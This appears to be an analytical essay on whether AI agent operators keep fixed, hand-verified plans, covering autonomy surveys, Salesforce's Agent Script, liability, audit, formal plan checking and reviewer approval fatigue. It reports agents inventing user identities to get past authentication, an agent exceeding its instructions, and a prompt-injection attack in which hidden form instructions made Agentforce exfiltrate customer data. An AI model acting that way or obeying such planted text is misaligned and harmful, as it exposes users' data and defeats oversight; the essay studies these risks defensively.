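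In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps doctors get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and finally identifies risks, but it decides how to carry out each step. Only one of the 20 agents explored freely, in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

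In the survey, 68 percent of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent for fewer than five. Only 60 people answered that question, so even with a random sample the margin of error on the 68 percent would be about 12 points.

The interviewed teams said they fixed the sequence to keep the agent controllable and to let experts oversee it. They limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the model's plans varied from run to run, and long runs were slow. In the survey, 38 percent put technical performance, which included reliability, first among their development priorities, while only 17 percent chose compliance and 3 percent governance. Model prices hardly mattered to the teams, who considered them negligible next to the pay of the experts who would otherwise do the work.

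Newer models did not always help either. Teams had fitted their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour, so an upgrade could break a working agent. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones.

The sample is far from random. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies could decline to take part. The researchers also looked for successful deployments, so they would have missed an operator whose agent ran without a fixed workflow, failed and was withdrawn. They present their numbers as evidence of how developers think, not as estimates of how common each design is.

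A structured workflow also differs from a hand-verified plan library. Nobody has seen in advance the actions the insurance agent will choose within each step, so its workflow is closer to runtime generation inside a fixed outline. At most 16 of these 20 agents therefore have a verified library, and the real number could be much lower.

People disagree about why developers kept agents under such tight control. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think the models were not good enough. In December 2025 they tested models as support staff in a simulated online shop for computer parts, and the best failed about 40 percent of the tasks. Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate design choice. If Ritchie and colleagues are right, we would expect operators to have loosened their control in 2026 as models improved.

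### Autonomy in 2026

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how much agents are allowed to do without human approval. In October, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70 percent of organisations let agents act without a person's sign-off. But *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which people verified 69 percent of agents' decisions. In July, *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that 90 percent of retailers and every wholesale firm surveyed allowed agents only to look things up.

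Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. A company with one agent that sends meeting reminders by itself and fifty that only suggest replies would count towards the 70 percent, even though people check most of what its agents do.

Some of the figures are also unstable. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of companies that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 percent said they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, but in August only 56 percent did. Companies rarely change their minds that quickly, so the July and August surveys probably reached different kinds of respondents.

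Studies of particular kinds of work find more caution. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classified 1,535 responses from software developers by the most autonomy they would accept for a task. At the median, they would let AI produce the work but wanted to approve it before it took effect. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports on interviews at twelve companies. Seven used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks with checks on the output, and one had several agents passing work to each other. Even at Anthropic, where Claude leads 26 percent of AI research and development work, it does not work fully autonomously in any part the company measured, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

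Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used its coding agent for 750 sessions let it run without approvals in over 40 percent of sessions, twice the rate for new users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

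All of these findings concern supervision, not who wrote the agent's plan, so they are weak evidence about whether operators are dropping plan libraries.

Two other surveys are relevant to premise 5. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 75 percent of 1,667 executives had seen governance, risk or compliance delay something AI was meant to do. So operators are being slowed by something other than the models' ability, although the delayed work may still go ahead. The second survey, by the consultancy EY, suggests that controls on agents are weak. EY found that in the past year 99 percent of organisations had a problem or near miss with an agent that required someone to step in. Yet 41 percent let agents make or approve important business decisions, and only 6 percent could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their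 agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. EY advises companies on such controls, so it benefits if they appear inadequate.

### Salesforce and Agent Script

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is a prominent example of a company that moved back towards fixed steps. In October 2025 it announced Agent Script, a language for writing if-then rules into the agents that customers build with its Agentforce product (The Letter Two, *Salesforce’s Agentforce 360 Aims to Help Companies Escape ‘AI Pilot Purgatory’*, 2025). In December, the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models.

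Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive at Salesforce, said "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also drifted off task when users asked distracting questions. A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was retreating from language models and said it was only being more deliberate about using them.

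In the older version of Agentforce, the model chose every action as the conversation went along, so the same request could take two different routes on two days. Agent Script separates logic, which runs as ordinary code, from prompts, which the model interprets. Salesforce's guide for software architects uses a bank transfer as its example:

1. The agent asks for the two accounts and the amount. Code checks each answer, and a variable that records whether the checks have passed stays false until all of them are valid.
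2. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit. If the amount is too high, the variable goes back to false. The model then offers the customer three options, which are to send the maximum, split the money into several transfers or contact support.
3. The agent confirms that the account has enough money.
4. The platform shows the model the transfer tool only when the variable is true. Before that, the model cannot make a transfer, whatever the customer writes.

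The last step is much stronger than telling a model not to make the transfer yet, but it depends on code setting the variable. The guide warns authors never to leave that to the model, which might allow the transfer at the wrong time.

Salesforce had a commercial reason to stress that models are unreliable, since it was about to sell a remedy. The remedy also doesn't prove that scripts bring in more business. After Salesforce's 2025 conference, the research firm Forrester noted in *Salesforce Dreams Of The Agentic Enterprise* the company's claim of 6,000 paying Agentforce customers, but found little adoption or impact from agents when it talked to those customers itself.

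Since then, Salesforce has expanded both its fixed workflows and its agents that plan their own work. The new Agentforce became generally available in February 2026, and Salesforce later extended Agent Script to voice agents. In September it released seven ready-made agents (Rijo, 2026, *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*). One, Marshall, runs back-office processes in a fixed way and records every action. Another, Hunter, looks for sales. If a salesperson asks Hunter to rescue deals that are at risk, it sets a measurable goal, writes a plan and works on it for weeks. Salesforce intends to move more agents onto the system that runs Hunter and eventually let customers build their own. Hunter was still a pilot on 18 October, according to *Salesforce's Hunter agent gets Demandbase intent data with no extra contract* (Rijo, 2026).

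Operators tend to keep fixed workflows where mistakes do more harm. A bad sales email does little damage, while a mistake in the back office can corrupt a company's accounts. The return to fixed steps may also have been partly temporary. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* compares today's agents to interns who need a script until they have proved themselves, and the company expects the scripts to become more flexible.

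Salesforce has already loosened one script in this way. An agent that answered customers' questions began recommending competitors' software, so the company forbade it to mention any other company's product. The agent then couldn't help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The new instruction is a reasonable fix for a brittle rule, but it again leaves the model to decide which products to mention.

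### Whether a script is verified or merely fixed

Agent Script makes the parts written as code run the same way every time, but it does not ensure that a person has checked them for harm. In the bank transfer example, if the limit is there to cap losses from a stolen account, offering to split the money into several transfers defeats it. The script would still run exactly as written, and only a reviewer who asked what the limit was for would notice the problem.

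A reviewer also has to know how the platform runs a script. According to Salesforce, code in the block before the model's turn runs again after every tool call, so a payment placed there could go out twice. Code in the block after the model's turn does not run if the agent shows the result of certain actions directly to the user. A reviewer might reasonably approve a script with a safety check in that block, even though the check would sometimes not run.

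Salesforce's development advice makes careful review less likely. The company recommends testing different scripts on real customers and keeping those that perform best, with fixed guardrails to keep errors within an acceptable range. This is a sensible way to improve sales conversations, but hand verification means finding errors before a plan runs.

In August 2012, the stock-trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes by running fixed steps that nobody had checked properly. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and no second technician reviewed the work. The old code on that server ran as written and sent millions of unwanted orders, with no model involved.

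An operator can test whether its reviewers really check plans. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing people who approve an agent's actions by measuring how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted faulty proposals. The same method would work for plans. Suppose the online shop mixes 20 refund plans with deliberate errors into the normal queue and the reviewer catches all of them. The shop could then be 95 percent confident that the reviewer misses fewer than about 14 percent of such errors, which is useful but still not very reassuring for a bank.

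Agent Script makes hand verification easier because a person can read the conditions and their order in one place. Whether anyone verifies a script depends on the customer who writes it. Most scripts are probably best described as fixed, and some as curated.

### Liability for errors

An operator who has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger whose grandmother had died that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

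A verified plan for bereavement fares would have avoided that mistake. But the tribunal also considered it irrelevant whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. An operator is therefore liable for errors in hand-written plans too, so the decision favours whichever method makes fewer errors. A record of careful checking may still help an operator show that it took reasonable care.

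Liability also deters an operator only if the victim notices the harm and can trace it to the operator. The passenger had a screenshot of the conversation. Suppose instead that the online shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a year, and in 2 percent of them it wrongly convinces a customer that they are not owed a $50 refund. Those 2,000 customers lose $100,000 in total. Most will believe the agent, and if one in a hundred successfully claims the refund, the shop pays out $1,000. The shop would have little reason to pay for a better plan to save that amount.

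The threat is more serious when one error causes a large and obvious loss, such as an injury from a faulty product that the agent told a customer to keep using. An insurer might then require verified plans as a condition of cover. So far, though, insurers have tended to look for ways to avoid covering such losses. In January 2026 the data company Verisk released standard wording that lets American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If a policy excludes all harm that a language model contributes to, the exclusion may still apply when the model only chooses among checked plans, so an operator gains little from restricting it that way.

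### Rules on approving changes

Some regulators must approve a product before it is sold, and the approval covers a particular design. In the United States, the manufacturer of a hospital drug pump must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the pump's safety or effectiveness. A pump that wrote a new dosing procedure for every patient would be very hard to fit into this system, even if its procedures were better on average than the approved one.

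Since 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a plan for future modifications along with a medical device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without seeking approval again. This resembles an agent plan with blanks to fill in, where the regulator checks the permitted range instead of each value.

These rules are the clearest exception to premise 5, because they apply even when the new design would work better. But they do not require a person to write the procedure. A manufacturer could use a model to draft the pump's software, then submit it for approval in the usual way, so the rules are a stronger barrier to runtime generation than to substitution.

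The rules also apply only to products where regulators could see the harm and trace it to the product. A pump that gives ten times the right dose leaves an injured patient and a record of the flow rate. If an appointment-scheduling agent keeps pushing one group of patients to the back of the queue, their conditions may get worse without anyone connecting this to the agent. No regulator has to approve each change to the agent's scheduling procedure. Even for the pump, the manufacturer first judges whether a change is significant enough to report.

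### Audit

In an audit, an operator has to show an outsider what it did and why. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and outside auditors must also examine the controls at larger companies. If an agent at a listed company issues refunds, they end up in the accounts. Part of Salesforce's case for scripts is that "the agent decided" is not an acceptable answer in a compliance review.

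A fixed plan makes the auditor's job easier. The auditor can read it once, test a sample of transactions against it and assume the others followed the same steps. If the agent wrote a new plan for each of 50,000 refunds, the auditor could infer much less about the rest from a sample.

But a complete record can serve much of the same purpose without a verified library. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap et al., 2026) describes a system at Zafin, a banking software company, where agents add features to the company's products. People set the order of the steps and the points that need approval, and the agent chooses how to do each step. The system saves the agent's plan, the prompts, the outputs and the test results. It also keeps old versions of each workflow, so an auditor can see which one applied at the time.

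Zafin's developers and their supervisors estimated that the system had reduced effort by 38 percent on one product and 76 percent on another, across 49 feature requests. Zafin employees wrote the paper, and they treat these figures as descriptive because they had no comparison group. Still, the case shows that a company can keep detailed records for auditors while letting an agent write its own plans. The need for an audit is a stronger reason to have a fixed outline and good records than to have people check plans in full.

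An audit also covers only what its rules define as important. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. A thousand wrongly refused refunds of $50 add up to $50,000, which would be too small to mislead a large retailer's investors. Auditors also cannot examine actions that the operator never recorded. Zorz reports that only 49 percent of organisations could audit everything their agents did.

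### Protection against hijacking

Language models read instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. In September 2025 the security company Noma demonstrated such an attack on Agentforce. Its researchers put instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed the hidden instructions, collected customer data and sent it to a web address the researchers controlled. Salesforce had listed that address as trusted, but its registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for five dollars.

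An agent that commits to its plan before it reads the enquiry is harder to hijack. If the plan is to open the record, summarise it and show the summary to the employee, hidden instructions can still spoil the summary, but they cannot add a step that searches the customer database. Plans with blanks to be filled in from the text need more care, because a step that sends a message to whatever address appears there lets the attacker choose the address.

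The protection comes from fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text, regardless of who writes the plan. A model could write a new plan from the employee's trustworthy request and only then open the enquiry. A plan library has a clearer advantage when the request comes from a stranger. The online shop's agent has to read a customer's email to find out what to do, so if it also writes the plan, an attacker can influence the plan through the email. With forty stored plans, the worst an attacker can do is trigger the wrong refund or fill in a false detail.

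Stored plans also protect the people who check them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind on attacks that wear out human reviewers with requests for approval, or show them harmless-looking summaries. Someone who reviewed a plan before the attacker sent anything is not exposed to these attacks.

Here too, the operator may never suffer any consequences. If an attacker copies the shop's customer list and uses it for fraud a year later, the victims are unlikely to know where the attacker got their details. Salesforce also fixed the flaw without requiring verified plans, by stopping its agents from sending data to web addresses not on an enforced list.

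### What a more reliable model would change

To see which of these reasons would last, imagine a model that almost never makes an ordinary mistake.

| Reason to keep fixed plans | Effect of the more reliable model | What else could remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | It disappears, soonest where errors are cheap. | Hard limits that make errors harmless |
| Liability | It shrinks along with the number of errors. | Terms that leave customers with the loss |
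| Rules on approving changes | They stay until someone amends them. | Approval in advance for a wide range of changes |
| Audit | The operator still has to explain what the agent did. | Complete records of what each agent did |
| Security | It remains unless the model also resists deliberate attacks. | Limits on tools and data that hold under any plan |

Security remains a concern even as a model makes fewer ordinary errors, because an attacker can keep trying. If a hidden instruction works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Once the attacker finds wording that works reliably, the model's average error rate hardly matters. An operator would have to test the model against people who are trying to break it, and new attacks could make the results out of date.

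Reliability depends on more than an agent's success rate, since agents that are right about equally often can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review agents needed on 750 questions about patients' records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 percent, but to reach 76 percent with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent. An operator can relax its checks sooner if the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to which answers are wrong.

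Many operators already plan to relax their fixed workflows. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, an agent needs approval for every job it submits. The developers keep a record of failures and corrections, and they would let the agent resubmit a repaired job without approval once that record gives them evidence that it can do so reliably.

A few operators refuse on principle to let agents run open-ended work unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a company whose agent finds gaps in an important data platform and can start jobs to repair them. The company would not allow it unsupervised open-ended work, however capable it became. But no law or contract appears to require this restriction, and the paper's framework also lets an organisation give an agent more freedom as its confidence in the agent grows.

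## Whether machine checking can take over from hand verification

Premise 2 assumes that people do the checking. But a language model can draft plans, and if a program can check them, even a large verified library might take little work to maintain. This objection is serious because rechecking made large libraries so laborious. The hypothetical library of 4,000 interdependent plans needed 400,000 rechecks a year, which would take people 200,000 hours. A program that needs one second per recheck could do them in about 111 hours of computing.

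A machine can realistically check simple rules within a second. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one of AgentProof, a program that checks workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 agent workflows AgentProof examined, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent broke a rule about human approval.

### Following a plan through its states

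A checker needs a written description of every action. An action's *preconditions* are the facts that must be true before it runs, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. The *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, give the standard definition. In its simplest form, an action with preconditions *P* that removes the facts *D* and adds the facts *A* can run in state *s* only if *P* ⊆ *s*, and the new state is

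*s*′ = (*s* \ *D*) ∪ *A*.

All other facts stay as they were. The operator also lists forbidden states, and the checker compares each new state with that list.

Suppose the online shop owes a customer a refund for a cracked kettle, and the customer asks for a new kettle instead. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Must be true before | Stops being true | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve kettle | Kettle in stock | Kettle in stock | Kettle reserved |
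| Cancel refund | Refund open | Refund open | – |
| Ship kettle | Kettle reserved | Kettle reserved | Kettle shipped |

The shop pays all open refunds at midnight, so it forbids any state in which a refund is open and the kettle has shipped. Otherwise the customer could get both. A model drafts two plans:

| | Plan A: reserve, cancel refund, ship | Plan B: reserve, ship, cancel refund |
|---|---|---|
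| Start | Refund open, kettle in stock | Refund open, kettle in stock |
| After step 1 | Refund open, kettle reserved | Refund open, kettle reserved |
| After step 2 | Kettle reserved | Refund open, kettle shipped: forbidden |
| After step 3 | Kettle shipped | – |

Plan A passes and Plan B fails, although both use the same actions and would end in the same state. A test that checked only the final state would have missed the problem with Plan B.

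Suppose the model drafts a third plan, which cancels the refund, then reserves the kettle and ships it. This plan also passes. But if another customer buys the last kettle just after the agent cancels the refund, the customer with the cracked one has neither a refund nor a replacement. A careful reviewer might have noticed this, but the checker misses it because nobody wrote a rule against it and because the descriptions assume that only the agent's own actions change the stock.

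Real plans also branch on results that nobody knows in advance. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles this by tracking a description of every possible state at each point. In the paper's example, a model writes a plan for cancelling an airline reservation. The plan looks up the booking, cancels it if it is no more than 24 hours old, and otherwise refuses. Every step can run, but the airline also requires the agent to check before cancelling that the passenger has not flown any of the flights. The checker finds a path to the cancellation that skips this check, so it rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool. The model then gets the error message and tries again.

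Machine checking only works if the checker can tell what each step may do. It can't if a step lets the model write any database query. *SPA* (2026) therefore describes a planning language that excludes arbitrary computation, so that a program can decide whether a plan is safe without running it.

### Plans that come with a proof

A plan with loops may have far too many paths for a program to follow one by one, so someone has to prove that the plan works on all of them. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient runs a small proof checker, which is routine even when the proof was very hard to find, and does not need to trust the supplier.

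*Proof-carrying plans* (Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to planning. In its example, a robot has to stack three blocks, with *a* on *b* and *b* on *c*. The plan is to pick up *b*, put it on *c*, pick up *a* and put it on *b*. For each step, the proof shows that the current facts include the action's preconditions, then updates the facts for the next step. If the plan had the robot pick up *a* while still holding *b*, no proof would exist, because picking up a block requires an empty hand.

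Language models can now write such proofs for much more general plans. Stein and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol for plans in the form of programs that solve every task of a given kind, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks each step. In one kind of task, a man walks down a one-way path to a gate where he must tighten some nuts, and each spanner works only once. The general plan is to pick up every spanner on the way. The model produced a plan and a valid proof for 12 of 13 kinds of task. Previously, researchers usually had to show by hand that plans like these always worked.

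A general plan is much like a stored plan with blanks. A reviewer can try a few ways of filling in the blanks, but a proof covers all of them. AI systems now write very large computer-checked proofs in mathematics, so proofs are getting easier to produce, and producing them is unlikely to remain the main obstacle for business plans. However, the problems were tidy benchmarks, and people still had to tell the system which tasks counted as valid and which facts always hold.

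*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for each action instead of for a whole plan. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that lets the agent spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the agent cannot prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. The agent later receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport elsewhere, and that fails too.

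The agent can plan as it likes within these limits, so the family gets firm guarantees without a plan library. But the hotel ratings come from a language model that both sides agreed to use. The proof shows only that this model rated the hotel at least 7, so the hotel may still not be good. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing an agreement cannot correct mistakes in its terms.

### Soteria's results

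Soteria is a good test of the objection to premise 2 because it combines a library with new plans. People and a model turn a company's policy into formal rules and prepare a set of checked sub-plans, such as "cancel" and "refund". For each request, the model combines these sub-plans into a plan, and a program checks the combination. This check addresses harmless steps that become dangerous together, at least for dangers that the rules describe.

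In a test on airline requests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed number of attempts when the model could use the sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself. Checked sub-plans may therefore remain useful even when nobody stores complete plans.

On 207 tasks with four models, agents using Soteria never broke a rule, but Soteria blocks any action that would break one of the rules, and the researchers counted violations of those same rules. The success rates are therefore better evidence. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks and 90 percent of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56 and 47 percent for the best alternatives.

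A further test on the airline tasks shows how much of the safety came from checking plans:

| Set-up | No rule broken, GPT-5.4-mini | No rule broken, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 74% | 54% |
| Checked plan | 80% | 56% |
| Checked plan built from sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with each action checked as well | 100% | 100% |

Checking only the plan made little difference, partly because the agent could depart from it. A plan does not constrain a language model unless other software enforces it. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan.

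On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent, though it never averaged more than $0.80 a task. Unfinished work may be a bigger problem. On a third set of tasks, involving files and documents, an unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 percent, but only 12 percent without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 19 percent, all within the rules. An operator who counts only completed tasks would see a fall from 30 to 19 percent and might loosen the rules. Machine checking therefore does not remove capability pressure, which can weaken the rules instead of the plans.

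Blocking unsafe actions without offering an alternative can work poorly. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a system blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to get past authentication. The verified systems in the review handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions, which is enough for a refund but not for a long software project.

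### Models that maintain their own skills

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automates a different part of the upkeep. One model carries out tasks using written skills. After each task, a second model reads the record and can add, rewrite or delete skills. The researchers trained this second model on groups of related tasks, rewarding it mainly when its changes helped with later tasks in the group. They also rewarded it for making valid edits, keeping the collection short and writing skills that a third model rated highly.

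On simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and heating it, this raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 47.9 to 61.2 percent. When the same trained model managed Gemini 2.5 Pro's skills, Gemini's success rate rose from 66.4 to 80.2 percent. The gains were smaller in a simulated online shop: Qwen3-8B rose from 9.8 to 16.5 percent and Gemini from 38.4 to 41.3 percent.

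As training went on, the second model added fewer skills and revised existing ones more often, work that XCON's maintainers found very hard. Targeted training also seems to matter more than general ability, since Qwen3-8B did worse, at 50.7 percent, when Gemini 2.5 Pro maintained its skills without such training.

So machines can probably take over much of the work of keeping procedures useful, but the rewards don't penalise harm. If the shop's agent completed more refunds by never asking for proof of damage, this training would encourage a skill that tells it not to ask. An operator would still need a separate checker with its own rules, and a skill written in ordinary prose is hard to check this way.

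### Writing the rules and keeping them true

With machine checking, people have to maintain the rules and the tool descriptions instead of every plan. This could take much less time, because thousands of plans may use the same few tools. Suppose the 4,000 plans use 50 tools, each tool changes once a year, and updating a description takes four hours. The updates would then take 200 hours a year. If 25 rules also change each year and take four hours each, the total is 300 hours. Maintaining the same library by hand took 4,000 hours, even when each change affected only two other plans.

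These numbers are invented, but real rule sets can be small. Soteria's three rule sets had 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and each took a few hours to write with a model's help. If operators can do the same for their own policies, premise 2 is false for many large libraries. Total upkeep would depend on the number of tools and rules, and adding another plan would take almost no extra work.

The difficulty with machine checking is getting the rules right. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found that they had written some of Soteria's rules incorrectly and left others out. A checker can verify that a rule is well formed, but not that it means what its author intended. In an older benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's formal descriptions of planning problems were valid in form 96 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 25 percent. Current models should do much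 better, but someone still has to compare each rule with what its author meant.

A mistake in a rule also affects every plan. Suppose a model drafts 100 plans that are dangerous in the same way. Reviewers who each miss 5 percent of such plans would let about five through. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rule against this danger is missing, the checker will usually stop all 100 but will sometimes pass them all. But adding the missing rule lets the checker stop every one.

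Tool descriptions can also become outdated. If the payment provider changes its refund command, a checker using the old description may keep approving plans that no longer issue refunds. Soteria reduces this risk by comparing each tool's result with its description and stopping if they don't match. But this doesn't help if the tool reports success and the money never arrives.

Many office tasks have no agreed rules to formalise. Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026), in *Agents on a LEASH*, built an agent that screens papers submitted to an AI journal. It checks the web page before and after every small action to confirm, for example, that it has clicked "Login". People reviewed its first 91 decisions. It was usually right, but it sometimes judged whether submitters' answers to three questions were good enough, although its instructions explicitly told it not to and its job was only to check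 that they had answered. Checks on the clicks could not catch this mistake, because the agent had clicked correctly.

The same is true of a reply to an angry customer. The shop can forbid the agent from promising more than $50, but it would struggle to write a formal rule against being condescending.

### When reviewers stop reading

An operator might have people approve the plans that models write, but this preserves hand verification only if those people read the plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention.

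Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of requests for permission to act. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment in which it replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check based on a language model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

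The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made the automated check the default. But the gap is very large, and the decline during a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

People seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3 percent of its requests for permission. That is encouraging, though many may have wanted a different result rather than spotted a danger. They also saw far fewer plans than commands. A reviewer approving a hundred refund plans in a morning might well start reading them no more carefully than commands.

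A plan can also give reviewers false confidence. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. Several assumed the agent had done what its plan described, so they checked the plan instead of the work. The Soteria experiment suggests this assumption is risky. Some developers also took passing tests as proof the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's output for anything odd. One had delivered a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit".

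Reviewers' time is probably better spent on the rules than on the plans. Someone can read 40 rules carefully in an afternoon, but not 4,000 plans. But if a model also drafts the rules, and managers ask for hundreds of them, reviewers may start skimming the rules too.

### Stored plans and freshly checked ones

Plans that machines write and check preserve only some of the assurances of a hand-verified library. The operator gets a guarantee that the agent will not do certain listed things, provided that the rules and descriptions are correct and software enforces the rules on every action. For the listed harms, this is usually better than a person's review, but it gives no protection against harms that nobody thought to list.

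Harm from doing too little is easy to leave off the list. A plan that refuses every refund never overpays, so it would pass rules designed only to prevent overpayment. The shop also needs a rule that the agent must pay a customer who meets the conditions for a refund.

If the rules cover every harm that matters, a freshly checked plan is as safe as a stored one, and storing plans only saves time and computing. Simple payments may come close to this. A payment tool can block any transfer except to the card that paid, and any refund above the purchase price, and the remaining rules are few enough for a person to check. Stored plans will stay safer for much longer in work such as medical advice, where people often recognise a harmful plan without being able to state the rule it breaks.

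Where the rules have gaps, stored plans are still safer because the operator can learn from their use. Suppose one plan in 10,000 passes the checker but does harm. A library of 40 plans has a 0.4 percent chance of containing such a plan, while an agent that writes 1,000 fresh plans a day will produce one about every ten days. If the library also handles 1,000 runs a day, the average number of harmful runs is the same, since a bad stored plan would run about 25 times a day. But once somebody notices the harm, the operator can delete the stored plan. Deleting a fresh plan doesn't help, because it has already run, so the operator has to work out which rule was missing before the agent writes another plan with the same fault. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes makes this worse by trying one request after another until a harmful plan passes.
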